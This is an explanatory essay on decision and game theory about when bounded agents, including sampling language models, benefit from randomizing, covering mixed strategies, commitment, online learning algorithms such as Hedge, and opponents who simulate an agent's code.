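# When Bounded AI Agents Should Randomize, and When Randomness Can Be Exploited

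## Random choice, expected utility and the case against coin flips

An agent chooses at random when it lets a chance device, such as a coin, a die or a random-number generator, determine what it does. The practice is common. Penalty takers in football vary the side they shoot to, medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random, and the Go program AlphaZero chooses which moves to explore partly at random. Language models usually draw each word from a probability distribution.

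Under the standard assumptions of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, a coin flip can match the best available option but never improve on it. The two-line proof is correct, but it applies to an ideal agent. The agents that people build or meet are bounded, meaning they have limited memory, computing time or ability to form beliefs. Whether a bounded agent should ever randomize depends on which of the proof's assumptions fail in its case.

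### Actions, states and strategies

An outcome depends on the agent's action and on the state, which is a fact about the world that the agent does not control and may not know. A utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. When the agent does not know the state, it can calculate each action's expected utility by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to expected utility theory, the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility.

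The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a long walk and a 60 percent chance of rain. Taking an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If carrying the umbrella has utility 4, getting wet 2 and walking dry without it 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

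Many problems involve more than one choice, so the theory compares whole plans. A pure strategy fixes one definite action for every situation the agent can distinguish. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the agent draws once before play. Under a behavioural strategy, the agent makes a new draw at each decision point. For a driver with two stop signs ahead, "stop at the first, drive through the second" is a pure strategy. Tossing one coin at home to decide whether to stop at both signs or drive through both is a mixed strategy, and tossing a new coin at each sign is a behavioural one.

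For a single decision, mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that they are also equivalent for several decisions if the agent has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it has seen or done. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) gives a compact modern statement of the theorem. The driver can imitate the coin tossed at home by tossing at the first sign and repeating the same choice at the second, but only if the driver remembers the first sign.

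### Why no mixture beats its best ingredient

Write p(s) for the probability of state s, U(a, s) for the utility of action a in that state, and EU(a) for the expected utility of a. Let the agent take action a with probability δ(a). The value of randomizing this way is

V(δ) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a, s) = Σₐ δ(a) EU(a)

V(δ) ≤ maxₐ EU(a)

The first line shows that expected utility is linear in the action probabilities, so the mixture's expected utility is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its actions. The second line holds because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

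*Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) applies this to a driver at a stop sign on an empty road, an example from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Stopping costs 1.1 in time, fuel and wear. A patrol officer is watching with probability 0.1, and the fine is 20, so driving through has an expected cost of 2 (counting an unpunished drive as free). Deciding by a fair coin has an expected cost of 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.55, which is better than driving through but worse than stopping. In general, driving through with probability q has an expected cost of 1.1 + 0.9q, which is lowest when q is zero, so the driver should always stop.

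The exception is a tie. If the chance of an officer were 0.055, both actions would have an expected cost of 1.1, and so would choosing between them with any coin, fair or biased. Even then, the theory permits using a coin but doesn't require it. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, adds that a coin does not really break the tie, since allowing coins turns two equally good options into infinitely many. He also describes an agent that strictly prefers a mixture as going out of its way to know less about its own action than it could.

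### What the proof takes for granted

The argument needs four things to be true.

- The state does not depend on how the agent chooses. Whether an officer is hiding near the junction has nothing to do with the driver's coin.
- The agent has usable probabilities for the states.
- The agent can carry out any deterministic plan, including plans that require it to remember what it did earlier.
- The agent acts alone, on an objective it trusts. It has no need to coordinate with others in the same position, and its utilities measure what actually matters.

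If any one of these fails, randomizing can pay.

The case against coin flips fails most visibly when the state depends on the agent's choice. In rock-paper-scissors against someone who learns the agent's probabilities before moving, any bias lets the opponent win more often than they lose, so an even three-way split is best. Icard's version of the independence assumption is fairly weak, since it rules out only a causal influence of the choice on the state. An opponent who is just good at guessing satisfies it, even though the agent's leaning towards rock is then evidence that the opponent expects rock.

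The way of choosing can also change the payoff directly. Zollman imagines an acquaintance who offers two cookies of different sizes and will think you greedy if you take the large one and falsely modest if you take the small one, but who approves of people who flip a coin for it. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, makes a more general argument of this kind about regret. A diner must choose between two restaurants, one worth 10 and the other 5, but has forgotten which is which. Either choice has an expected utility of 7.5, minus the expected regret of choosing wrong. Shao argues that people blame themselves less when a coin made the choice, so flipping has the higher expected utility. If the diner is 51 percent sure that restaurant A is better, then before regret is counted, going to A is worth 7.55 and flipping is worth 7.5. Flipping is still better if it reduces expected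 regret by more than 0.05.

Cases like these probably do not count against the proof. Zollman points out, about people who enjoy flipping coins, that once the flip itself has value, "dinner at A, chosen by coin" is a different outcome from "dinner at A". Flipping the coin is then a new option with its own payoff rather than a mixture of the old ones. Shao's argument also depends on human psychology, so it gives an agent without regret no reason to randomize.

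Missing probabilities are a more serious problem for the case against coin flips. In Zollman's example, a traveller can book a short layover or a long one and knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20 and 70 percent. A rule called Γ-maximin judges each option by its lowest expected utility over that range. Suppose the short layover is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one, and the long layover is worth 0.2 without a delay and 0.7 with one. (Zollman leaves the last two values open.) Each option's lowest expected utility is 0.3, which the short layover reaches when the chance of a delay is 70 percent and the long one when it is 20 percent. Because the two options do badly under different probabilities, the expected utility of choosing between them with a fair coin never falls below 0.425, which makes the coin flip strictly better than either option under Γ-maximin.

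The drawback is that when the coin lands and the traveller learns that she has the short layover, her guaranteed level drops back to 0.3, and by her own rule she should want to toss again. Zollman finds some form of this problem in most theories that let an agent strictly prefer a mixture, and several defenders of imprecise probabilities reject Γ-maximin for broadly this reason. An agent that acts on its draw without reconsidering avoids the endless tossing, but its preferences still shift when it learns the outcome.

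Doubt about the objective has the same structure. Suppose another traveller cannot say how to weigh family against career. One flight is worth 1 to his family and 0 to his career, and the other is worth 0 to his family and 1 to his career. Either flight could be worth nothing, depending on the correct weighting, but choosing by a fair coin flip has an expected value of 0.5 under every weighting.

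### Icard's two reasons to randomize

Icard reduces the case for randomizing to two reasons. One, which he calls banal, is that an agent with no time left to think should take the option that seems best so far, even if that option is to flip a coin. A penalty taker can't reliably predict the goalkeeper's move during the run-up, but can guarantee an even chance of picking the right side by choosing at random. More thought might have produced a better option (whether it always would is disputed), but the kicker has no time for it.

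The other reason is limited memory. Icard shows that a random device can be strictly useful to an agent that can deliberate indefinitely without penalty but can't store everything it observes. No deterministic plan that fits in the available memory can produce some kinds of behaviour, so the proof has no suitable option within the mixture to compare the mixture with. This claim is stronger than the one about time pressure because the randomness is part of the best design, not a substitute for deliberation the agent skipped.

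Leonard Savage, a founder of expected utility theory, wrote in 1962 that "the need for randomization presumably lies in the imperfection of actual people". Icard identifies which imperfections create that need. Zollman is more skeptical. He accepts that forgetful agents have perhaps the strongest case for randomizing, but argues that in most other cases the benefit comes from being unpredictable to someone else. In those cases, he holds, an agent would lose nothing by knowing exactly what it was about to do, as long as the other party could not predict it.

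### Chance, pseudorandomness and unpredictability

Zollman's point depends on distinguishing different meanings of "random". A process is physically random if earlier conditions don't determine its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* gives radioactive decay and quantum measurement as the best candidates. If a particle has a definite spin along one axis and a physicist measures it along a perpendicular one, each of the two results has probability 0.5, and on the orthodox reading no hidden fact decides between them. Chance in this sense is a feature of the process, not its result. A coin placed heads up on a table shows the same face as one that lands heads after a toss. In Stanford's alumni magazine, Icard makes the related point that a chance process can produce an orderly string and a process without chance can produce a disorderly one.

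A pseudorandom generator starts with a short random seed and deterministically stretches it into a long string that looks random to a limited observer. Language models typically use one to sample their words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that the output will be the same if the model, its input, the sampling settings, the numerical environment and the generator's internal state are all the same. Deployed systems also vary for reasons that no seed controls, such as a changed web page or the way a server groups requests into batches.

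Whether something is unpredictable depends on the observer. *Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle, 2005) proposes that randomness is a special case of unpredictability, and so depends on what someone is able to know. You can decide who washes up by checking whether a clock's second hand points to an odd or an even number, but this doesn't work against an opponent who can see the clock. Similarly, a generator's output may look like noise to every user of a system, while an engineer who has the seed can predict all of it. Cryptography needs sequences that practically no computing observer can predict, and nobody has yet proved that methods for producing them exist.

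### Sampling temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score sᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where T is the sampling temperature. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which describes how to train a small network on the softened outputs of a larger one, gives 1 as the normal setting.

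*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which "The dog chased" has three possible continuations: "cat", "ball" and "car". The probabilities below are based on scores of 2, 1 and 0, respectively, although the paper uses 0.1 for "car". Two of the rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

| Temperature | "cat" (score 2) | "ball" (score 1) | "car" (score 0) |
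|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the top token's probability is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67 percent. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. A token one point ahead of another is 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1, 7.4 times at 0.5 and 1.6 times at 2. As the temperature falls towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and the limit is greedy decoding, in which the system always picks the most probable token. As the temperature rises, the probabilities approach equality. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being picked.

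A model that samples follows a behavioural strategy, making a new random draw at every token. If it is an agent with tools, one different token may lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that, given the same message, may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another and recommend escalation in a third.

Always taking "cat" earns a score of 2, while sampling at temperature 1 earns 1.58 on average. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (Lee-Jenkins, 2025) gives the standard result that softmax probabilities uniquely maximize the expected score plus the temperature T times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. In the example the entropy is 0.83, so sampling totals 2.41, compared with 2 for always taking "cat". Without the entropy term, the total is linear in the probabilities, so the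 proof against mixing applies and a pure choice is best. A token's score is the model's estimate of how well the token continues the text. It is not a utility, since the likeliest next word may not begin the most useful answer.

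## Mixed strategies against an opponent who tries to guess the move

The argument against randomizing assumes that the state does not depend on how the agent chooses. This assumption fails when an opponent studies the agent before picking a reply, because the reply is part of the state and depends on the agent's strategy.

### A penalty kick

Suppose a kicker and a goalkeeper choose sides at the same moment. The table gives the kicker's chance of scoring, with left and right as the kicker sees them.

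| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Kick right | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the goalkeeper knows which way the kicker will shoot, a kicker who always goes left scores 50 percent of the time and one who always goes right scores 60 percent. A strategy's security level is the payoff it guarantees whatever the opponent does, so the best security level of any pure strategy here is 0.6.

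Now let the kicker go left with probability p. Her chance of scoring is

against a dive to the left: 0.5p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.3p

against a dive to the right: 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.3p

As p rises, one chance falls and the other rises, so the lower of the two is greatest where they are equal. This happens at p = 1/3, where both are 0.7. Kicking left with probability 1/3 therefore guarantees a 0.7 chance. The exact odds matter, because choosing sides with a fair coin guarantees only 0.65.

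The goalkeeper can do the same calculation. If he always dives left, he concedes up to 0.8, and if he always dives right, up to 0.9. Diving left half the time holds the kicker to 0.7 wherever she shoots. With pure strategies, she can guarantee only 0.6 and he can hold her only to 0.8, but when both mix, the two figures meet at 0.7.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing closes the gap in every finite two-player zero-sum game, meaning a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives the theorem in its modern form. If u is the first player's expected payoff, p and q are the two players' mixed strategies, and a and b are single actions of the first and second player, then

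max over p of [min over b of u(p, b)] = min over q of [max over a of u(a, q)]

On the left, the second player learns the first player's probabilities before replying, and on the right the order is reversed. The two sides are equal by the minimax theorem, so knowing an optimal opponent's probabilities gives a player no advantage. This shared number is the value of the game. A computer can find it quickly, even for large games, by solving a linear program that chooses the probabilities to make v as large as possible while keeping v no greater than the payoff against any single reply.

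### Why mix if every action pays the same?

Against a goalkeeper who dives left half the time, the kicker scores 0.7 whether she kicks left, kicks right or mixes the two. The two players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The penalty kick has no equilibrium if the players can't mix, but John Nash proved that every finite game has one if they can. Zollman points out, however, that a player who knows the others are playing their part of a mixed equilibrium has no positive reason to play her own.

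A slight change in the kicker's beliefs can make randomizing worse than always kicking to one side. If she thinks the goalkeeper dives left 51 percent of the time, kicking right scores 0.702 and kicking left 0.696, so she should always kick right. Icard makes the same point about rock-paper-scissors, where a player who thinks rock is even slightly more likely than the other moves does best by always playing paper.

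Some game theorists defend mixing as insurance. On this view, the kicker uses the one-third mixture because it is the only strategy that guarantees her 0.7 whatever the goalkeeper does. Zollman replies that guarantees have no special value in standard decision theory. Under that theory, the kicker should maximize expected utility given her beliefs, and a guarantee helps only if the opponent would adjust to a change in her strategy. He illustrates this with matching pennies, where Ann wins if two coins show the same face and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Ann goes from showing heads half the time to showing it 75 percent of the time. If Bob's beliefs about her must stay true, he will now always show tails, and she will lose 75 percent of the time. But this requires Bob to know that she has changed, and it is unclear why he would.

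An opponent can plausibly guess a player's move by learning her strategy. If a poker player keeps the same strategy for years, her regular opponents can work it out, and they may then seem to know her move in advance in any single hand. Zollman describes a match between the professional Annie Duke and Erik Seidel, who knew her play well. Whenever she changed it, he adapted faster than she did. She switched to a strategy meant to limit how much he could gain from his skill, and she won.

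John Harsanyi gave a different answer, known as purification, in which nobody randomizes. Each player has a small private reason to prefer one action, such as a sore ankle or a patch of wet grass in the penalty kick, which the other player can't see. Suppose the kicker's reason is worth anything from 3 percentage points in favour of left to 3 points in favour of right, with all values equally likely, and the same is true of the goalkeeper's. In equilibrium, the kicker goes left when her reason favours left by more than about 1 point, which happens 33.5 percent of the time. The goalkeeper dives left unless his reason favours right by more than about 0.1 points, so he dives left about 52 percent of the time. Each player almost always has a strict preference, but their choices look random to each other. As the private reasons shrink towards zero, these frequencies approach the mixed-strategy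 equilibrium values of one third and one half.

In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger treated a player's mixed strategy as a description of what the other players believe that player will do. They wrote, in a passage Zollman quotes, that "players do not randomize; each player chooses some definite action".

Zollman finds these answers useful for modelling games but doubts that they justify randomizing, since an agent can keep others guessing without being uncertain itself. His clearest example simplifies a poker model that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell published in 1949. Two players, a bettor and a responder, each put in a dollar. Each has a card with a number between 0 and 1. The responder's card is face up, and the bettor's is hidden. The bettor can bet two dollars or check, and the responder can call a bet or fold.

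If the face-up card is 0.5, the bettor should bet with every higher card and bluff with half of the lower ones, so that one bet in three is a bluff. A responder who calls then wins three dollars one time in three and loses three dollars otherwise, for an average loss of one dollar, the same as folding. To choose when to bluff, the bettor could toss a coin whenever the hidden card is low, or she could bluff with every card below 0.25 and check with every card from 0.25 to 0.5. The two methods look identical to the responder because the hidden card is already random. Poker writers add that a player can base her choices on details that her opponent doesn't know she is using, such as how long she has been at the table.

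A bounded agent can make itself unpredictable by choosing its move at random, and this is often the easiest way. A hidden deterministic rule works just as well as long as the opponent doesn't discover it.

### Beliefs or equilibrium?

A dispute in *Management Science* in 1982 was about where a player's beliefs about an opponent should come from. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) explored what happens to game theory if players treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief. On this approach, the kicker should use everything she knows to assign a probability to the goalkeeper's dive, as she would with the weather, and then take the best action. Much of the standard classification of games loses its importance, including the line between zero-sum games and others, while whether a game is played once or many times matters more.

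Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this ignores information. If the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, there are limits on what each can reasonably believe about the other, and equilibrium theory is a way to work them out. He added that the theory can help players form sensible expectations even when they doubt each other's rationality.

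Harsanyi's point doesn't give the kicker a reason to mix in the penalty kick. If she reasons about a rational goalkeeper, she concludes that he dives left half the time, which makes her indifferent again. The dispute does affect how she should treat other evidence. If she has watched his last fifty dives and seen him go left forty times, she should use this record under Kadane and Larkey's approach, while equilibrium play ignores it. Against a goalkeeper who really does dive left 80 percent of the time, her options are as follows.

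| Chance of kicking left | Guaranteed chance of scoring | Chance against this goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 1/5 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The equilibrium mixture scores 0.7 against every goalkeeper, including this one, so here the kicker does six percentage points worse than by always kicking right. The loss can be much larger in other games. Someone who mixes evenly in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round.

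Exploiting a weak opponent has its own risk. If the goalkeeper notices that the kicker now always goes right, the kicker's chance of scoring drops to 0.6. She can compromise by kicking left one time in five, which gains about two percentage points against the predictable goalkeeper and risks four against a clever one. The case for playing safe is even weaker outside zero-sum games, because maximizing one's own minimum payoff can leave both players worse off, as Zollman notes.

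### Committing to a mixture in public

A kicker could announce that she will go left one time in three and lose nothing, because this mixture scores 0.7 against any reply. In games where the players' interests only partly conflict, a player can even gain by announcing her mixture. Conitzer shows this with a game between a leader and a follower. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
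|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower move at the same time, U is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so he plays L, and each of them gets 1. If the leader can instead commit to D, and the follower sees this before moving, he plays R and she gets 2.

She can do even better by committing to a mixture of 49 percent U and 51 percent D. The follower expects 0.49 from L and 0.51 from R, so he still plays R. The leader gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. She can get as close to 2.5 as she likes by moving the odds closer to even.

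Here the leader does strictly better by mixing than by committing to either pure move, and neither player needs to be indifferent. The proof that mixing can't help doesn't apply, because the follower's move depends on the leader's probabilities. If the leader committed to U, for example, the follower would play L.

The leader gains from mixing only if the follower sees the odds but not the draw. If she tosses a coin first and then commits to the result, the follower sees U or D and replies to that, so she never averages more than 2. The commitment also has to be binding, because once the follower has settled on R, the leader would rather play U for certain, and if he expects her to do so, he will play L.

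Conitzer and Korzhyk's *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* gives a simple proof of Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir's result that a leader who commits to the best mixture gets at least as much as she would in any correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the advice. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so being able to commit to a mixture never hurts the leader. But she can do worse than in the simultaneous game if she can commit only to a pure strategy. In the penalty kick, that would cut her chance of scoring from 0.7 to 0.6.

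The best mixture to commit to is also easier to compute than an equilibrium. Conitzer explains that the leader's best mixture can be found by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions. Computer scientists know of no fast algorithm for finding even one Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game.

Security planning is the main practical use. A guard can't be everywhere, and attackers can watch the patrols for weeks before they choose a target. For example, one guard might protect two terminals, where a successful attack would cause a loss of 3 at terminal A and 1 at terminal B. He stops any attack at the terminal where he is. If he always stays at A, the attacker goes to B and the loss is 1. If he chooses at random and is at A three quarters of the time, the expected loss is 0.75 wherever the attacker goes. But if he randomizes evenly between the terminals, the attacker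 chooses A and the expected loss is 1.5, which is worse than if he always stayed at A.

In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR, which solves a much larger version of this problem to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. In January 2009, officers at checkpoints it had scheduled found guns in several vehicles. Those finds are weak evidence for randomizing, because there was no comparison schedule and the number of attacks deterred, which matters most, can't be observed. Other agencies have used the same approach to assign air marshals to flights, patrol ports and check train tickets.

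### Many rounds against an adaptive adversary

In a repeated game, an adaptive adversary can pick each move after seeing the agent's earlier actions. For example, a program might have to predict a sequence of bits, one per round. If the program is deterministic, an adversary who knows it can run a copy, see the next prediction and choose the opposite bit, so the program is wrong in every round. The copy also lets the adversary work out the whole sequence in advance, without watching the game.

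After 1,000 rounds, the program has made 1,000 mistakes. One of the two rules "always predict 0" and "always predict 1" would have made at most 500. The program's regret, its shortfall compared with the best single fixed choice in hindsight, is therefore at least 500. Guessing with a fair coin gives 500 expected mistakes on any sequence, half as many as the program made. But this method learns nothing from earlier bits, so we would still expect 500 mistakes even if every bit were 1.

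The weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1989, does learn. It takes advice from N experts, which can be people, programs or fixed rules like the two above. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the algorithm predicts the bit for which the experts favoring it have more total weight, then halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, sets out its mistake bounds in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008).

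Let M be the algorithm's number of mistakes and m the best expert's. When the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong bit, so halving that weight removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total is at most N(3/4)^M. It is also at least (1/2)^m, the weight of the best expert alone. So

(1/2)^m ≤ N(3/4)^M

M ≤ (m + log₂ N) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log₂ N)

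The randomized version keeps the same weights but predicts each bit with a probability equal to its share of the weight. Let Fₜ be the share behind the wrong bit in round t. The chance of a mistake in that round is Fₜ, and halving multiplies the total weight by 1 − Fₜ/2. Taking logarithms and using the fact that ln(1 − x) ≤ −x gives

−m ln 2 ≤ ln N − ½ Σₜ Fₜ

expected M = Σₜ Fₜ ≤ (2 ln 2)m + 2 ln N ≈ 1.39m + 2 ln N

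With 16 experts, the best of which makes 20 mistakes, the deterministic bound is about 58 and the randomized bound about 33. The deterministic version does worst when slightly more than half of the weight is on the wrong bit, because it is then certain to be wrong and its weights improve very little. The randomized version would be wrong only about half the time in that situation.

Halving reduces weights too quickly when even the best expert is often wrong. If the better of two experts makes 500 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, the randomized algorithm's bound is about 695 expected mistakes, which is worse than the 500 expected from a fair coin. The Hedge algorithm fixes this by reducing weights more gradually. Each expert has a loss between 0 and 1 in each round (for bit prediction, 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right), and Hedge multiplies the expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is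 a small positive number. It then picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follows it.

The proof again tracks the total weight W. From one round to the next, W shrinks by the average of exp(−η × loss), taken over Hedge's own probabilities. If Lₜ is Hedge's expected loss in round t, a standard inequality known as Hoeffding's lemma gives

ln(Wₜ₊₁ / Wₜ) ≤ −ηLₜ + η²/8

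Now add this up over T rounds. Write L for Hedge's total expected loss and L* for the best expert's total loss. The weight starts at N and ends at no less than exp(−ηL*), so

−ηL* ≤ ln N − ηL + η²T/8

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

L − L* ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

For two experts and 1,000 rounds, the regret bound is √(500 × 0.693), or about 19. The best η is about 0.074, so an expert loses about 7 percent of its weight for each mistake, rather than half. Against the adversary who makes every deterministic predictor wrong 1,000 times, Hedge with the two trivial rules makes at most about 519 expected mistakes. If every bit is 1, it makes at most 19. The bound grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so over 100,000 rounds it is 186, less than 0.2 percent of the rounds.

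Hedge sets its probabilities with the softmax formula, where each expert's score is minus its total loss and the temperature is 1/η. If the temperature is too low, the algorithm is almost deterministic and the adversary can exploit it, but if it is too high, the algorithm ignores what it has learned.

Hedge also lets a player exploit a weak opponent while giving up little safety. Suppose the kicker takes 1,000 penalties and uses Hedge to choose sides, learning after each kick which way the goalkeeper went. Because she doesn't know in advance how he will play, she may score less than she would have by always kicking to the better side, but the expected shortfall is at most about 19 goals. Whatever he does, always kicking to one of the two sides would have scored at least 700 expected goals, so she can expect at least 681. If he dives left 80 percent of the time, always kicking right would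 score about 760, so she can expect at least 741. The equilibrium mixture would score an expected 700 in both cases.

### The dispute over "worse than random"

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, a leading advocate of Bayesian probability, believed that every randomized method has a nonrandomized alternative that gets better results from the same data but, in the published wording that Icard quotes, "requires more thinking". The weighted majority algorithm looks like a counterexample, since the mathematics seems to show that it does better with added noise.

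Yudkowsky defends a position close to Jaynes's in *Worse Than Random* (2008). His example is a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A program that enters 0-0-0-0 forever would improve by entering random combinations, but only because it was doing worse than random by repeating a combination it had reason to know would fail. A deterministic program that uses the same knowledge to try each combination in order does better still. It needs about 80,000 tries on average, while random entry with repeats needs about 160,000. Yudkowsky makes exceptions for adversaries who try to predict the agent and for cases where using all of one's knowledge would take more computing than it saves.

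Yudkowsky applies the adversary exception to weighted majority. The randomized and deterministic versions have the same weights and receive the same feedback, so randomizing gives the algorithm no extra information and only makes it go against its own best guess some of the time. The randomized version's better bound comes from a worst-case analysis in which the environment has access to everything about the algorithm except its random bits. If the environment also has those bits, the bound fails. Yudkowsky predicts that the deterministic version will do better on ordinary problems, where the environment isn't adversarial. A reader who simulated both versions with independent experts found that the deterministic one did do better, and that both did far better than their bounds.

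He also objects that a lower ceiling on mistakes doesn't prove that an algorithm makes fewer of them. That is logically correct, but here the deterministic predictor actually reaches its ceiling, because an adversary who runs a copy of it can make it wrong in all 1,000 rounds. Extra computation can't protect any deterministic predictor, since the adversary can copy that too. Jaynes's principle is therefore false as a claim about every situation.

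Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. He accepts that randomness never helps if the probabilities of the inputs are fixed, because the proof against coin flips then applies. But he holds that randomness can help enormously when those probabilities are unknown.

In Aaronson's example, a string of n bits contains exactly n/4 ones, all in either the left half or the right half, and the task is to find out which half. Any deterministic method may have to check n/4 + 1 bits, because the first n/4 may all be zeros. A method that checks random positions finds a one with probability 1/4 each time, so it needs about four checks on average. For a million bits, the random method still averages about four checks, while a deterministic method may need 250,001.

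The randomized method is fast on average for every string, because the average is over coin flips that the agent makes itself. Some readers objected that Aaronson was comparing an average with a worst case, and that a sensible deterministic method is also fast on average. But that holds only if the strings come in a suitably random order, which the agent doesn't control.

Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics but objected to the phrase "worst case". He wanted to replace it with a description of a superintelligent adversary who can read all of the agent's mind except its random bits. Aaronson answered that computer scientists plan for such an adversary because they don't know what inputs will arrive and would rather not rely on a guess, not because they believe the world is one. Yudkowsky responded that an environment too orderly to treat as random probably has patterns that the agent would do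 better to exploit. He thinks the agent should work out its probabilities and act on them, but Aaronson replied that getting those probabilities is the hard part.

*The Power of Noise*, a 2014 essay that sides mostly with Aaronson, argues that a rock-paper-scissors player who keeps losing should start randomizing, even if her opponent is just a better player than she is. The essay also gives an engineering reason to plan for the worst case. Engineers build software from parts that should work on any valid input. If a part works well only when its inputs follow a certain probability distribution, nobody can check that condition by looking at a single input, and every part that feeds it has to keep to that distribution.

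Another of the essay's examples involves no guessing opponent. A seller values an item at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500, so they can't agree on a price for an outright sale. If the buyer instead pays $450 for a 50 percent chance of getting the item, each gains $50 on average. They could flip a coin to decide who gets the item. They could also use an event that both consider 50 percent likely, but they may not trust each other's claims about how likely they think it is.

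Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying what the environment can observe. The table compares two predictors over 1,000 rounds. One always predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and the other runs Hedge over the two trivial rules.

| Environment | More common bit so far | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Bits arrive at random, 700 of them ones | about 300 mistakes | at most about 319 |
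| Adversary knows the algorithm but not the draws | 1,000 mistakes | at most about 519 |
| Adversary knows the algorithm and the draws | 1,000 mistakes | 1,000 mistakes |

Jaynes and Yudkowsky are right about the top row, where randomizing can only add mistakes. Nobody in the dispute denies that randomizing helps in the middle row. They disagree about how an agent should act when it can't tell which row it is in. Randomizing adds at most 19 mistakes if the environment is harmless and prevents at least 481 if it is hostile, so in this example the agent should randomize unless it is at least 96 percent sure that nobody is playing against it. An agent with good evidence about its environment may well be that sure. In the bottom row, Hedge has no protection, because its protection depends entirely on keeping the draws secret.

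## Predictors who can simulate the agent

Random draws are harder for a program to keep secret than for a person, because anyone with the program's code can run a copy and watch what it does. How much the copy reveals depends on where the program gets its random numbers.

### What a simulation reveals

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a player called Bob who sends a robot to play on his behalf. His opponent, Alice, can pay to analyse the robot before the game. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the robot picks each move with probability one third, using its own random-number generator. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns these probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, so she gains no advantage. With pure-strategy simulation, she learns the exact move the robot will draw and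 wins every time.

The timing of the draw also matters. Bob could own three robots, each with a different fixed move, and pick one at random to send. The overall odds are the same as before, but either kind of simulation now reveals the move, because the robot Alice analyses is deterministic. Randomizing protects Bob only if the robot makes the draw after the analysis and Alice can't reproduce it. She can reproduce it if the robot uses a pseudorandom generator and she has the seed.

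In zero-sum games, Bob should want his coin to be as private as possible. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves that when Alice can buy pure-strategy simulation, at any price, every equilibrium gives her at least her value of the game and gives Bob at most his. Mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals only the odds, doesn't hurt Bob if his robot plays the minimax mixture, because knowing those odds gives Alice no advantage. But when both players could gain by cooperating, a private coin can hurt its owner.

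### A trust game that a private coin ruins

In the 2024 paper's main example, Bob's robot offers Alice an investment. If she lends the robot $100,000, it can either earn a $40,000 profit and split that with her or steal the money. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, Alice's first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

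Without simulation, Bob does best to send a thief, so Alice walks out and neither gains anything.

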